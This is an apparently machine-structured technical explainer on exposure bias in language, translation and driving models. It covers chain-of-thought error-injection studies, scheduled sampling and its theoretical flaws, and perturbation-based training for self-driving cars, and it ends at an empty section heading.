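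With greedy decoding, GPT-2 can get stuck repeating itself. In one example from Chiang and Chen's *Does exposure bias really matter?*, it described a game as "a bit of a hit" again and again. They asked people to distinguish the text GPT-2 had written before such loops from real text, and people were right 78% of the time. The model had apparently begun to go wrong before the loop started, as exposure bias would predict.

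But a model can keep repeating a sentence that contains no mistake. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that in more than 90% of cases, a model becomes more likely to write a sentence after that sentence has appeared once. If the history contains "I love oranges" and the model has just written "I love" again, "oranges" becomes more probable. Each further repetition raises the probability until it levels off. Some of the excess error under greedy decoding therefore probably comes from a tendency to copy rather than from unfamiliar histories.

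Translation models can also hallucinate, writing fluent sentences that have nothing to do with the source. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on other subjects, including law, film subtitles and the Koran. Hallucinations made up 1–2% of translations of medical text and 33–35% of translations of text on other subjects. One model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it".

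To see why the models didn't recover, Wang and Sennrich paired sentences from the unfamiliar subjects with random, unrelated translations from the medical data and measured the probability the model gave to each word. For the first few words, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability. After that, it gave the words of both translations about the same probability, so its probabilities did little to prevent a hallucination from continuing once it had begun. On medical text, the model favored the correct opening much more strongly, so hallucinations rarely began.

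Wang and Sennrich also trained the models on the models' own complete translations, scoring each sentence as a whole. This reduced hallucinations on the unfamiliar subjects from 33% to 26% in their better model but did not improve translations of medical text. Exposure bias may therefore do little harm when the input is familiar and much more when it isn't. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on the models' own translations, because the new method also changed what the models were trained to optimize.

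### Wrong steps in a chain of thought

Current models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test how well models recover, researchers stop a correct chain partway, plant a flaw and let the model continue. If the model is adding 4, 7, 5 and 6 and the experimenter has changed the first total from 11 to 12, three things can happen:

- **Bypass:** the model writes 16 and 22 without mentioning the error.
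- **Self-correction:** the model points out that 4 + 7 is 11 and then continues correctly.
- **Propagation:** the model builds on the 12 and gives a wrong final answer.

Bypass is silent repair and self-correction is open repair. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, counted these outcomes in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed a number or an operation in some chains, and in others they added a misleading statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong answer was right. The flaw came 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. They used only questions the model had answered correctly without interference. The following percentages are the share of runs that still reached the correct answer, by bypass or self-correction:

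| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 78% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 37% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 95% | 97% | 83% |

The DeepSeek model, the only one of the three with special training in reasoning, recovered far more often on the exam questions and hard reasoning problems. The comparison isn't exact, because Jia and Mu included only its longer solutions.

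On school maths, Gemma recovered almost entirely by bypass. The question still contained the numbers, so Gemma could work out the answer without the altered step. On other tasks, the split between bypass and self-correction is unreliable. Jia and Mu had another language model sort the runs, and it classified between 4% and 89% of the recovered runs as bypass, depending on its instructions. The instructions did not affect the split between recovery and propagation. Human raters agreed with most of the recovery and propagation labels, but they found that some hard reasoning answers marked as wrong were cases of bypass. In a random sample of hard reasoning runs, they counted propagation in 24%, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The 59% in the table is therefore probably too low.

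The task's difficulty for the model mattered more than the kind of error. After a number was changed, Gemma gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of runs on school maths and in 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Adding 1 to the number did about as much damage as doubling it. Among exam subjects with the same question format, propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in general world facts. Propagation also fell from 33.5% for errors a quarter of the way through to 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through, partly because fewer steps remain after a late error.

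von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,157 problems in maths, science and logic that all the models had solved. At five points between 10% and 90% of the way through the chain, they introduced one of seven changes, such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. Another language model wrote the wrong steps, with instructions to make them plausible. Each model then continued its own altered chain eight times.

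Most of the models recovered from nearly every disruption, and the smallest did worst. In another test on the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues planted up to five wrong steps, starting 30% of the way through, and let the model write a paragraph after each. The table gives results for five of the models. The last column comes from the main experiment and shows how much longer the chain became after one wrong step, averaged over the five positions.

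| Model | Correct after one wrong step | Correct after five | Extra length after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63% | 46% | 32% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94% | 85% | 9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98% | 93% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% | 16% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 96% | 98% | 390% |

Phi-4's chains grew by 390% after a wrong step, but they grew by about as much when the planted step was correct, so the mistake does not explain the increase. In the other eight models, a wrong step made the chain 16% longer on average. The irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph lengthened chains much more, by at least 53% in every model and by 665% in the smallest.

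After most of the changes, the models wrote more sentences expressing doubt, often beginning with "Wait". Von Recum and colleagues tried adding that word themselves on the logic problems. This raised the share of problems solved in most attempts by 20.5 percentage points when they had inserted the start of an unrelated chain of thought 10% of the way through. After a wrong step, the share rose by less than one point. Most models already recovered from wrong steps, so they had little room to improve.

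Accuracy fell most consistently when another model paraphrased the chain of reasoning so far. The paraphrase kept the content the same in more than nine out of ten cases that von Recum and colleagues checked. The reasoning models then expressed doubt about half as often as usual, and in seven of the nine the chains became 22–62% shorter. A correct history can thus still lower a model's accuracy because its style is unfamiliar. This mismatch between familiar and unfamiliar histories is central to exposure bias, and here it arose without a mistake.

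Both 2026 studies used open models from 2024 and 2025 that are small by current standards. Since recovery generally improved with size and with training in reasoning, the strongest models of late 2026 may do better on the same problems. But they may not recover as well on problems near the limit of their own abilities, where Jia and Mu found that errors propagated most.

### Do earlier errors cause new ones?

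A wrong final answer may come from a single error that the model carried forward, so it doesn't show whether the model also became more likely to make new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects in their 2025 running-sum test, in which the model adds one number per turn. Their step accuracy counts an update as correct if the model adds the new number correctly, even when the previous total was wrong.

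Models that did not think before answering got worse as the task went on. Qwen3-32B almost never made a mistake on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still error-free. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce this result.

The decline could come from the growing length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in the model's own format, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than on the first turn even when the history contained no errors, so length alone caused some of their decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

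Larger models did better over long tasks but were no better at coping with earlier errors. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, each with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the way it began. That helps when a user provides correct examples, but it also makes another wrong sum likely after a page of wrong ones.

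Earlier errors no longer lowered the accuracy of the Qwen3 models when they thought before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have made the models less likely to continue the pattern of the text. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, and the models worked on each new turn without referring to their previous answers.

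Von Recum and colleagues' experiment with repeated wrong steps partly tests these explanations. They planted the errors in the model's thinking, where they remained in its context, and the best models still gave the right answer 99% of the time after five errors. Deleting old thoughts can't explain that, so training probably plays a part. But they scored only final answers, and five errors in one chain are a much milder test than a hundred turns of wrong totals.

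In models without this training, accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even when the models wrote out the steps. Asking models to check their previous total had mixed results. Gemma models improved at first, but the checks lengthened the history, so the models ran out of space sooner. Keeping only the most recent turns in the history worked better, though this is safe only when the model doesn't need the older ones.

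### Planted errors and a model's own

Planted errors can make models look either too fragile or too robust. Shuffled words are far stranger than anything a language model is likely to write, and in He and colleagues' experiment they did several times as much harm as the model's own text. The chain-of-thought experiments probably make models look too robust, because they used problems the model had already solved, so it could find the right step again. A model that makes a mistake because it has misunderstood the problem may well repeat it on a second look. The recovery rates of 90% and more may therefore overstate how often models recover from their own errors.

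Sinha and colleagues inserted the wrong totals into the histories themselves, keeping the right format. To study real mistakes, they examined records of failed runs by AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping on a website or moving objects around a simulated house. They estimate that 33% of the failures in the shopping test, 48% in the household test and 20% in a test of general assistants resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

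These percentages are based on judgements of written descriptions of the failures. We can't tell from them whether an agent would have succeeded without its early mistake, because a hard task can cause both the first error and the later ones. A better test would be to remove the mistake and run the model again, as Qiu and colleagues did with their search tool. Training on inserted errors leaves a similar uncertainty, because a model that learns to recover from those errors may still fail to recover from its own.

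## What does scheduled sampling do, and why is it disputed?

Scheduled sampling puts a model's own mistakes into its training history one token at a time, while keeping the reference text as the target. It is simple, it helped win an image-captioning competition in 2015, and researchers still use it. But Huszár proved in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* (2015) that it can teach a model the wrong probabilities, even with unlimited data.

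### A coin flip for every token

Suppose the adding model is training on the totals 11, 16 and 22, and its own first total is 12. In scheduled sampling, the training program makes a weighted random choice between putting 11 or 12 into the history. It chooses again for the next total, so a history can mix gold tokens with the model's own. The target for the second total is 16 even if the history contains 12.

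Bengio and colleagues' method either samples the model's token from its predicted probabilities or takes the most probable one. An untrained model's tokens are almost random, so training mostly uses the gold token at first and the model's own token later. They proposed three schedules for lowering ε, the probability of using the gold token, as i, the number of training batches completed, increases. With the constants in this table, ε falls to about 50% after 7,000 batches in each schedule.

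| Schedule | Gold probability ε | After 1,000 batches | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 − i/14,000 | 93% | 64% | 29% |
| Exponential | 0.9999ⁱ | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Inverse sigmoid | 1,000 / (1,000 + exp(i/1,000)) | 99.7% | 87% | 4% |

The inverse sigmoid schedule keeps almost all the tokens in the histories correct for a long time, then quickly switches to the model's own predictions. The linear schedule can stop at a chosen minimum share of correct tokens.

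Changing the model's parameters also changes how often it writes 12, and therefore the losses that follow. Bengio and colleagues ignored this effect by treating the chosen token as fixed. The model learns to predict 16 after 12, but it learns to avoid 12 only from the ordinary loss on the first total, not from the later losses that 12 causes.

Flipping the coin once per sequence, so that a history was either all gold or all the model's own, worked much worse than flipping it for every token, probably because consecutive mistakes amplified each other early in training. With a flip for every token, the model rarely trains on long stretches of its own output until the gold probability gets close to zero. At a gold probability of 0.5, a history of 20 tokens consists entirely of the model's choices about once in a million times.

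### Captions, parse trees and speech

In the main experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a recurrent network to describe photographs. This kind of network reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. They used 75,000 images for training and another 5,000 for evaluation. The three scores in the table measure overlap with human-written captions, and higher is better.

| Training method | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr |
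|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 28.8 | 24.2 | 89.5 |
| Teacher forcing with dropout | 28.1 | 23.9 | 87.0 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 24.3 | 92.1 |
| Scheduled sampling with random words | 29.2 | 24.2 | 90.9 |
| Always the model's own words | 11.2 | 15.7 | 49.7 |
| Ten teacher-forced models combined | 30.7 | 25.1 | 95.7 |
| Five scheduled-sampling models combined | 32.3 | 25.4 | 98.7 |

Scheduled sampling raised BLEU-4 by 1.8 points in this experiment, and a system trained with it came first in the 2015 captioning challenge on the same image collection. Training only on the model's own words performed very poorly. Dropout, a standard way to stop a model from memorising its examples by switching off random parts of the network during training, lowered all three scores.

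The fourth row reports an early test comparing synthetic mistakes with the model's own. Whenever the coin flip called for replacing the gold word, the training program inserted a word drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Bengio and colleagues wanted to know whether any disturbance of the history would help by discouraging memorisation. Random words raised BLEU-4 by 0.4 points and CIDEr by 1.4, while the model's own words raised them by 1.8 and 2.6. Random words therefore gave less than a quarter as much improvement in BLEU-4, but more than half as much in CIDEr.

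The captioning results don't show how much scores varied between training runs, so we can't tell how much of these differences is due to chance. In later translation experiments with five runs per method, BLEU typically had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 points. If captioning is similar, the 0.4-point gain from random words could easily be chance, but the 1.4-point difference between using random words and the model's own words probably isn't.

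The test also changed both the number of mistakes and how strange they were, even though the replacement schedule was the same. A word drawn at random from a vocabulary of 8,857 is almost always wrong and usually absurd, whereas the model's own word is often right or at least plausible. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem in their search tool by matching the number of wrong passages.

Bengio and colleagues trained a model to parse sentences by writing out each grammatical tree as a sequence of symbols. Scheduled sampling raised its F1 score, which rewards finding the right phrases and penalises wrong ones, from 86.5 to 88.1, and from 87.0 to 88.7 when the model also used dropout. With only 40,000 training sentences, the researchers could not tell whether the method had reduced exposure bias or made the model memorise less.

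In the speech experiment, the model assigned one of 180 sound labels to each short slice of a recording, based on the sound so far and the previous label. The error rates below are averages over three models. The rates with a gold history come from the validation recordings, and the rates in use come from the test recordings.

| Gold probability during training | Wrong labels with a gold history | Wrong labels in use |
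|---|---|---|
| Always 1 (teacher forcing) | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| Falls from 0.5 to 0 | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| Falls from 0.25 to 0 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Always 0 (own labels only) | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The same label usually applies to several slices in a row, so a teacher-forced model can do well by relying on the previous label. That stops working once the previous label may be wrong. The models trained mostly or entirely on their own labels relied on the sound instead. They did much better than the teacher-forced model in use, but more than twice as badly when the previous labels were correct.

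On the audio-labeling task, training only on the model's own output worked almost as well as scheduled sampling, although it had produced very poor captions. One likely reason is that each label belongs to a particular slice of sound, so the gold label is still the right target after the model makes a mistake. In a caption, one different word can change which word should come next.

### Why the objective is inconsistent

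Huszár's proof concerns sequences of two symbols. Suppose the data contain only "aa" and "bb", equally often, so the first symbol is random and the second always copies it. Teacher forcing can learn this perfectly. Now train with scheduled sampling at a fixed gold probability of 0.5, and look at the cases where the history is "a":

- Half the time, the "a" comes from the reference, so the target is always "a".
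- The other half, the model drew the "a" itself. The reference may be "aa" or "bb", so the target is "a" only half the time.

Overall, the target after "a" is "a" with probability

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each target occurs, so the model with the lowest loss copies the first symbol only 75% of the time. The other quarter of its output is "ab" or "ba", which never occur in the data. If a model already copied perfectly, this training would make it worse.

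For any fixed gold probability ε, the optimal model copies the first symbol with probability (1 + ε)/2. At ε = 0 this is 50%, so the model ignores the first symbol. More data or a larger model can't fix this because the error is in the training objective, and statisticians call such a method inconsistent. In Huszár's view, scheduled sampling pushes a model towards memorising which tokens are common at each position, regardless of what came before. Such a model may recover from mistakes more easily, but only because it relies less on the preceding tokens.

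Scheduled sampling won a competition despite being an inconsistent method. Huszár speculated that training had stopped before the model reached the optimum, and that the improvement came from a lucky combination of early stopping, random restarts, the model's structure and the schedule. The speech experiment offers some support for this, since models trained with sampling reached their best validation accuracy after about 9 passes through the data and then got worse, whereas the teacher-forced models peaked after about 14. Bengio and colleagues gave a different explanation, which was that they had left out the effect of the model's parameters on which tokens it drew.

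The argument also matters less when the task has only one right answer. If the input were a picture of the letters "aa", the second symbol would be "a" whatever the model had written first, so the targets wouldn't conflict. The running sum is like this, because the four numbers fix the second total at 16. A model trained with 16 as the target after both 11 and 12 can learn to recalculate the total from the numbers, which is a silent repair. The parsing experiment is close to this case, because most sentences have only one correct parse tree. Captioning does have conflicting targets, because a photograph has many good captions.

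### When the reference no longer fits

The conflicting targets in Huszár's proof are the same problem as the repeated "walk" in Ranzato and colleagues' example. *Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from translation. The reference is "We should comply with the rule", and a model that has written "abide" learns to write "with" next instead of "by".

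Such errors also appear in real output. *Dynamic Oracle for Neural Machine Translation in Decoding Phase* (2017) reports that a model trained with scheduled sampling wrote "the first round of talks talks", where the reference had "the first round of border talks". The model had skipped "border", so its next word should have been "between", but the reference had "talks" in that position. The paper found no promising improvement from scheduled sampling in translation. It proposes using a language model or an already trained translation system to choose a better target, an approach inspired by the dynamic oracles used in parsing.

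Zhang and colleagues kept the gold target and looked for histories that suit it better. Their model first generates several complete translations, all forced to the length of the reference, and takes the replacement words from the one that overlaps most with the reference. That translation's words tend to be in the same positions as the reference's, so the next gold word is more likely to fit. The match can still be poor, since the chosen translation could contain "abide".

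In Chinese-to-English translation, ordinary scheduled sampling raised a recurrent model's BLEU score from 37.73 to 38.94. Selecting whole translations raised it to 39.56, and adding random noise while the model chose its words raised it to 40.09. Almost half of the gain over ordinary scheduled sampling came from this noise, which made the histories more varied rather than better fitting. A transformer improved from 47.21 to 47.75 with replacements chosen word by word, and to 48.72 with whole translations.

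### Forgetting how to use a correct history

If scheduled sampling makes a model rely less on its history, the model should do worse when that history is right. Korakakis and Vlachos (2021) tested this in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained translation models with teacher forcing, then continued with scheduled sampling. They measured BLEU once with the models' own preceding words as history and once with the correct ones. The table gives the transformer results, averaged over five runs.

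| Training | German–English, own history | German–English, gold history | Vietnamese–English, own history | Vietnamese–English, gold history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 34.08 | 35.96 | 27.13 | 29.14 |
| Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 | 27.57 | 22.42 |
| Scheduled sampling with protection | 35.19 | 33.17 | 28.16 | 26.05 |

Scheduled sampling raised scores by about half a point in normal use but lowered them by more than six points on correct histories. Korakakis and Vlachos call this catastrophic forgetting, the usual term for a network losing an old skill while it learns a new one. The 2015 speech models had shown the same trade-off.

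Korakakis and Vlachos also measured how much each prediction depended on the source sentence and how much on the words already written. Teacher-forced models relied less on the source as the translation grew longer. Scheduled sampling weakened this decline, as Huszár's argument predicts. But Korakakis and Vlachos consider the change useful in translation, because the source sentence is always correct and the model's own words may not be.

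The models did not ignore their histories completely. If they had, they would have scored about the same with either history, but the German–English model scored 4.8 points lower when given the correct words than when given its own. It seems to have adapted to the kind of history it generates.

The protection in the last row is elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change parameters that matter for correct histories. It adds a penalty to the loss:

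λ × Σ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

Here θⱼ* is the value of parameter j after teacher forcing, θⱼ is its current value, Fⱼ estimates how important that parameter is for correct histories, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty recovered about half of the loss on correct histories and added another half point in normal use. The gains held in all four language pairs tested, including two with much larger datasets. People also rated 100 German–English translations from 1 to 5 for how well they conveyed the meaning. The average was 4.23 for teacher forcing, 4.35 for scheduled sampling and 4.41 for scheduled sampling with the penalty.

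### Similar words as mistakes

Another fix is to replace gold words with words of similar meaning. In *k-Neighbor Based Curriculum Sampling for Sequence Prediction*, O'Neill and Bollegala (2021) chose replacements whose standard word embeddings (numerical representations of words) were close to the gold word's. These synthetic mistakes can be generated without any output from the model, and they are far more plausible than random words.

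They tested recurrent language models on two collections of text. The figures are the lowest test perplexity (lower is better) for each method when the chance of replacement stayed constant or rose exponentially.

| Replacement | WikiText-2 | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 71.8 |
| Similar words | 121.5 | 72.2 |
| The model's own words | 121.5 | 69.5 |
| Both | 120.8 | 69.1 |

On WikiText-2, replacing words in the history with similar words worked as well as replacing them with the model's own, but on Penn Treebank similar words didn't help by themselves. Perplexity measures predictions after correct histories, so these results are little evidence about recovery. They do suggest that disturbing the history can reduce memorisation in small models, whatever its effect on exposure bias.

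O'Neill and Bollegala argue that their method avoids Huszár's objection because the replacements don't depend on the model, but this is only partly right. Suppose "a" and "b" are each other's nearest neighbours in the copying example, and the training program swaps the first symbol half the time. After "a", the target is then equally likely to be "a" or "b", so the best model again ignores its history. The replacement is harmless only if the new word should have the same continuation as the old one, as is often true of close synonyms.

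### Making it fast enough for transformers

The original scheduled sampling must generate each token before the next, which makes it slow for transformers. In Mihaylova and Martins's two-pass method, the first pass predicts all tokens in parallel from the gold history, and the second trains on a mixture of gold and predicted tokens. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues, 2019) extended this to any number of passes, each starting from the mixture produced by the previous one.

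In a single pass, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, so the mixed history can differ from what it would write in a rollout. If the adding model writes 12 in place of 11, it still bases its guess for the second total on 11, so the mixed history may be "12, 16". In a rollout, it might have written "12, 17". More passes bring the mixed histories closer to rollouts. If every token comes from the model and there are at least as many passes as tokens, mixed histories and rollouts have exactly the same distribution.

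On a small dialogue task, training ran at 47 steps per second with teacher forcing, 35 with one parallel pass and 0.13 with the original method. In the results table, average BLEU was 14.11 with teacher forcing and 14.73 with the best parallel setting. That is an improvement of 0.6 points, but the abstract gives it as 1.6.

The other results were mixed. Duckworth and colleagues got clearly better images from a model that generates them pixel by pixel, but only when the replacement probability was neither very low nor 100%. In summarisation, a model with 60 million parameters improved, but one with 210 million got worse under beam search: its ROUGE-2 score, which measures overlap with the reference, fell from 30.98 to 30.35. Translation did not improve, with a BLEU score of 28.57 using the method and 28.74 without it. Duckworth and colleagues suspect that translations are too short for the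 method to help, although Zhang and colleagues and Korakakis and Vlachos found gains there.

### Use in large language models

Large language models still learn from gold histories in pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training (*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey). Scheduled sampling never became common for these models because switching between training and generation for every token slows training and leaves many processors idle, according to *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (Cen, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

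Cen and colleagues instead generate the mixed histories between rounds of fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. They replace only 20% of the tokens, partly because the reference fits less well after larger changes. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 56.8% to 60.2% on the school maths problems of GSM8K, and from 13.1% to 14.6% on the harder MATH problems. The comparison favours the new method, though, because its model started from the ordinary fine-tuned model and trained for one more pass through the data.

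They also tested targets that fit the model's own history. The model first writes an answer without the reference answer. It is then given the reference answer and predicts what the next token should be at each position of its first attempt. Where a prediction differs from the token the model wrote, the prediction becomes the new target. In one example, the model had calculated 3 × 160,000 + 2,000 as 484,000, and the new target replaced the second 4 with a 2.

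This method reached 59.4% on GSM8K and 13.8% on MATH, slightly below the mixed histories. It did better on general questions, where a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's 10.4% of the time, compared with 9.1% for mixed histories and 8.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. In the arithmetic example, however, the only correction is at the wrong digit, because loss masking removes the positions where the prediction matches the original answer, including the zeros after the mistake. The example therefore teaches the model to avoid a mistake rather than to recover from one.

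*Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026), a more recent paper from Google DeepMind, compares scheduled sampling with its own variant, which blends the gold token with the model's predictions instead of choosing between them. Blending works because a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the training program can take a weighted average of two lists. The comparison used Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four sets of maths problems. The figures are average percentages of correct answers over five runs, with standard deviations.

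| Training | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 44.7 ± 0.9 | 14.4 ± 0.9 | 59.9 ± 0.8 | 38.2 ± 4.3 |
| Scheduled sampling | 46.4 ± 1.0 | 15.0 ± 1.8 | 59.8 ± 1.0 | 39.5 ± 2.3 |
| Blended tokens | 49.3 ± 0.6 | 16.2 ± 1.3 | 61.5 ± 1.0 | 42.1 ± 2.0 |

Scheduled sampling clearly helped only on GSM8K. Fahes and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the gold tokens' numbers. The best of seven noise levels reached 45.6% on GSM8K, a gain about half as large as scheduled sampling's, and none beat teacher forcing on MATH. Random disturbance also helped less than the model's own predictions in the 2015 captioning experiments.

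Blending keeps part of the gold token in nearly every position, so the reference usually remains a sensible target. When Fahes and colleagues let the model build more of the blended tokens on its own earlier output, accuracy eventually fell. They suspect this moves training too far from the teacher forcing used in pretraining. The target problem could also explain the drop, because the reference is less likely to fit a history that is closer to a real rollout. Blending lengthened training by 42%, and they tested it only on maths, with models of up to 9 billion parameters.

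Other recent variants apply scheduled sampling to units larger than a word. *Reason2Decide* (2025) trains a model to label a medical text and then explain the label. During training, the model's own label gradually replaces the correct one, so that the model learns to explain its own decisions. The mismatch between input and training target is severe here, because the target explanation was written for the correct label and may not support a different one.

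Two speech models modify the method. In *GenTSE* (2025), a frozen copy of the model supplies the predicted histories, which keeps those histories stable while the other copy learns. *AURAL* (2026) trains on both gold and predicted histories and increases the weight of the predicted ones over the first 500 updates. Its intermediate steps are continuous numbers, so it can also learn how each prediction affects later losses, which Bengio and colleagues had left for future work.

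Scheduled sampling is also used in physical simulation, for example in *SMORE* (2026) and in a model of nuclear accidents, *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026). The accident model replaces only the most recent state in its history with its own prediction, and does so at most half the time. Each target is still the true next state, which raises the same difficulty as in text, because the correct physics may lead from a wrong state to a different next state.

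## Why do perturbed demonstrations help cars and robots recover?

After a mistake, the correct training target often differs from the recorded one. That target is hard to find for text but usually obvious for a car on a road. If the car is half a metre too far to the right, it should steer left until it is back on the human driver's path. Developers of driving software therefore move the car off the expert's path in the training data and pair each new state with an action that brings it back. Robot researchers do something similar by disturbing a robot while an expert controls it, so in both cases the learner gets a sensible correction for each synthetic mistake.

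### Why the correct action is cheap

Suppose a car is driving at 15 metres per second along a straight lane, and the trainer shifts it d = 0.5 m to the right. It should be back in the centre, pointing straight ahead, after two seconds, or L = 30 m. One simple way back is an S-bend made of two equal arcs, the first to the left and the second to the right. Each arc covers half the distance and half the sideways shift, so for small shifts its radius is

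r = L² / (4d) = 900 / 2 = 450 m

The label for the shifted state is therefore a gentle left turn with a radius of 450 m. On a bend, the trainer adds this correction to the turn needed to follow the road.

The calculation needs only the car's speed, the recorded path and the size of the shift, which the trainer chose, so no expert has to look at the new example. The recording is still useful after the shift because the place the human driver reached two seconds later is still a good target for the car.

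Training on small shifts can also prevent large errors. A car that ends up at the kerb has usually drifted a little first, and a car that has learned to correct small drifts rarely gets that far. Practice close to the expert's path therefore improves the chance of recovery at each step, which keeps the total error from growing with the square of the run's length.

### From shifted cameras to simulated drives

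ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built in 1989, was the first system to learn to steer directly from sensor data by copying a driver, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020). It used a camera and a laser range finder. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) recount in *DART* that Pomerleau already saw that the car would steer towards the edge of the road and be unable to recover, which is the problem perturbation is meant to solve.

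In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA mounted three cameras behind the windscreen of a human-driven car. The left and right cameras showed what the middle one would see if the car were further to one side. For other shifts, and for all rotations, the researchers warped the image from the nearest camera, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorted cars, poles and trees, but they didn't consider it a big problem for training. They drew the shifts and rotations from a normal distribution with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers. They labelled each altered image with the steering that would bring the car back to the right position and direction in two seconds.

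On a typical drive in New Jersey, the trained system steered by itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. Bojarski and colleagues write that a car trained only on the human's driving would slowly drift off the road. But they report no test without the shifted images, so we can't tell how much those images contributed to the result. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* concludes that artificial shifts have been enough to stop errors accumulating in lane-keeping, which is only one part of driving.

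Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, did test training with and without perturbations. Waymo's self-driving network takes a drawing of the scene from above as input instead of camera images, so a program can redraw the scene with the car somewhere else without warping any images. For each perturbed example, they kept the start and end of a recorded drive, moved the midpoint by up to 0.5 m in each direction, and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. Then they fitted a smooth path through the three points, and the part after the midpoint showed the network how to get back. They threw out paths with impractically sharp bends and gave perturbed examples a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

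In one test, the simulated car approached a bend off-centre and at the wrong angle, in 20 variations. The network trained only on real drives recovered in none of them. Adding only perturbed examples to its training let it recover in the half with lower starting speeds. Two further versions, which also had penalties for collisions and for leaving the road and relied less on imitation, recovered in all 20.

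Perturbations alone were not enough in another test, where the network had to pass a parked car. Every version except the final one collided about half the time. The final version, which combined perturbations with the penalties and ignored the imitation loss in a random half of the examples, collided in 10% of cases. Perturbations also made the penalties more useful. The recorded drives contain no collisions, so a collision penalty has almost no effect once the network predicts the human's path fairly well. Some of the perturbed paths run into other cars or off the road, so the penalty continues to affect the network throughout training.

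A more recent driving system, from the company comma.ai, learned from its own mistakes rather than from random perturbations. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained their policy, the network that chooses the car's actions, on its own rollouts in a simulator with synthetic scenery. They forced the car 0.5 m sideways only to check their world model, a network that generates the video a car's camera would record after a given movement. The system is sometimes described instead as another case of random perturbation, including by Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, which tries to carry the driving recipe over to language models.

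The world model also produces the labels. It receives one second of video and positions from later in the recorded drive, and predicts how a human driver would get there from the simulated car's current state. Without this future recording, its predictions do not steer the car back from bad states. The recording serves the same purpose as the fixed endpoint in ChauffeurNet.

Goff and colleagues compared three policies in a separate driving simulator, starting the car with small offsets. One policy learned only from recorded drives. The other two learned from their own rollouts, one in warped camera images and the other in video from the world model.

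| | Recorded drives only | Rollouts, warped images | Rollouts, world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled into a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average error in predicting recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

None of the three policies trained on random shifts, so the results don't show whether training on the policy's own mistakes was necessary. But the policy with the lowest error on recorded drives drove worst, which suggests that accuracy on those drives is a poor predictor of recovery. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues' network trained on imitation alone predicted human paths more accurately than their final version but drove far worse.

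### Adding noise while the expert acts

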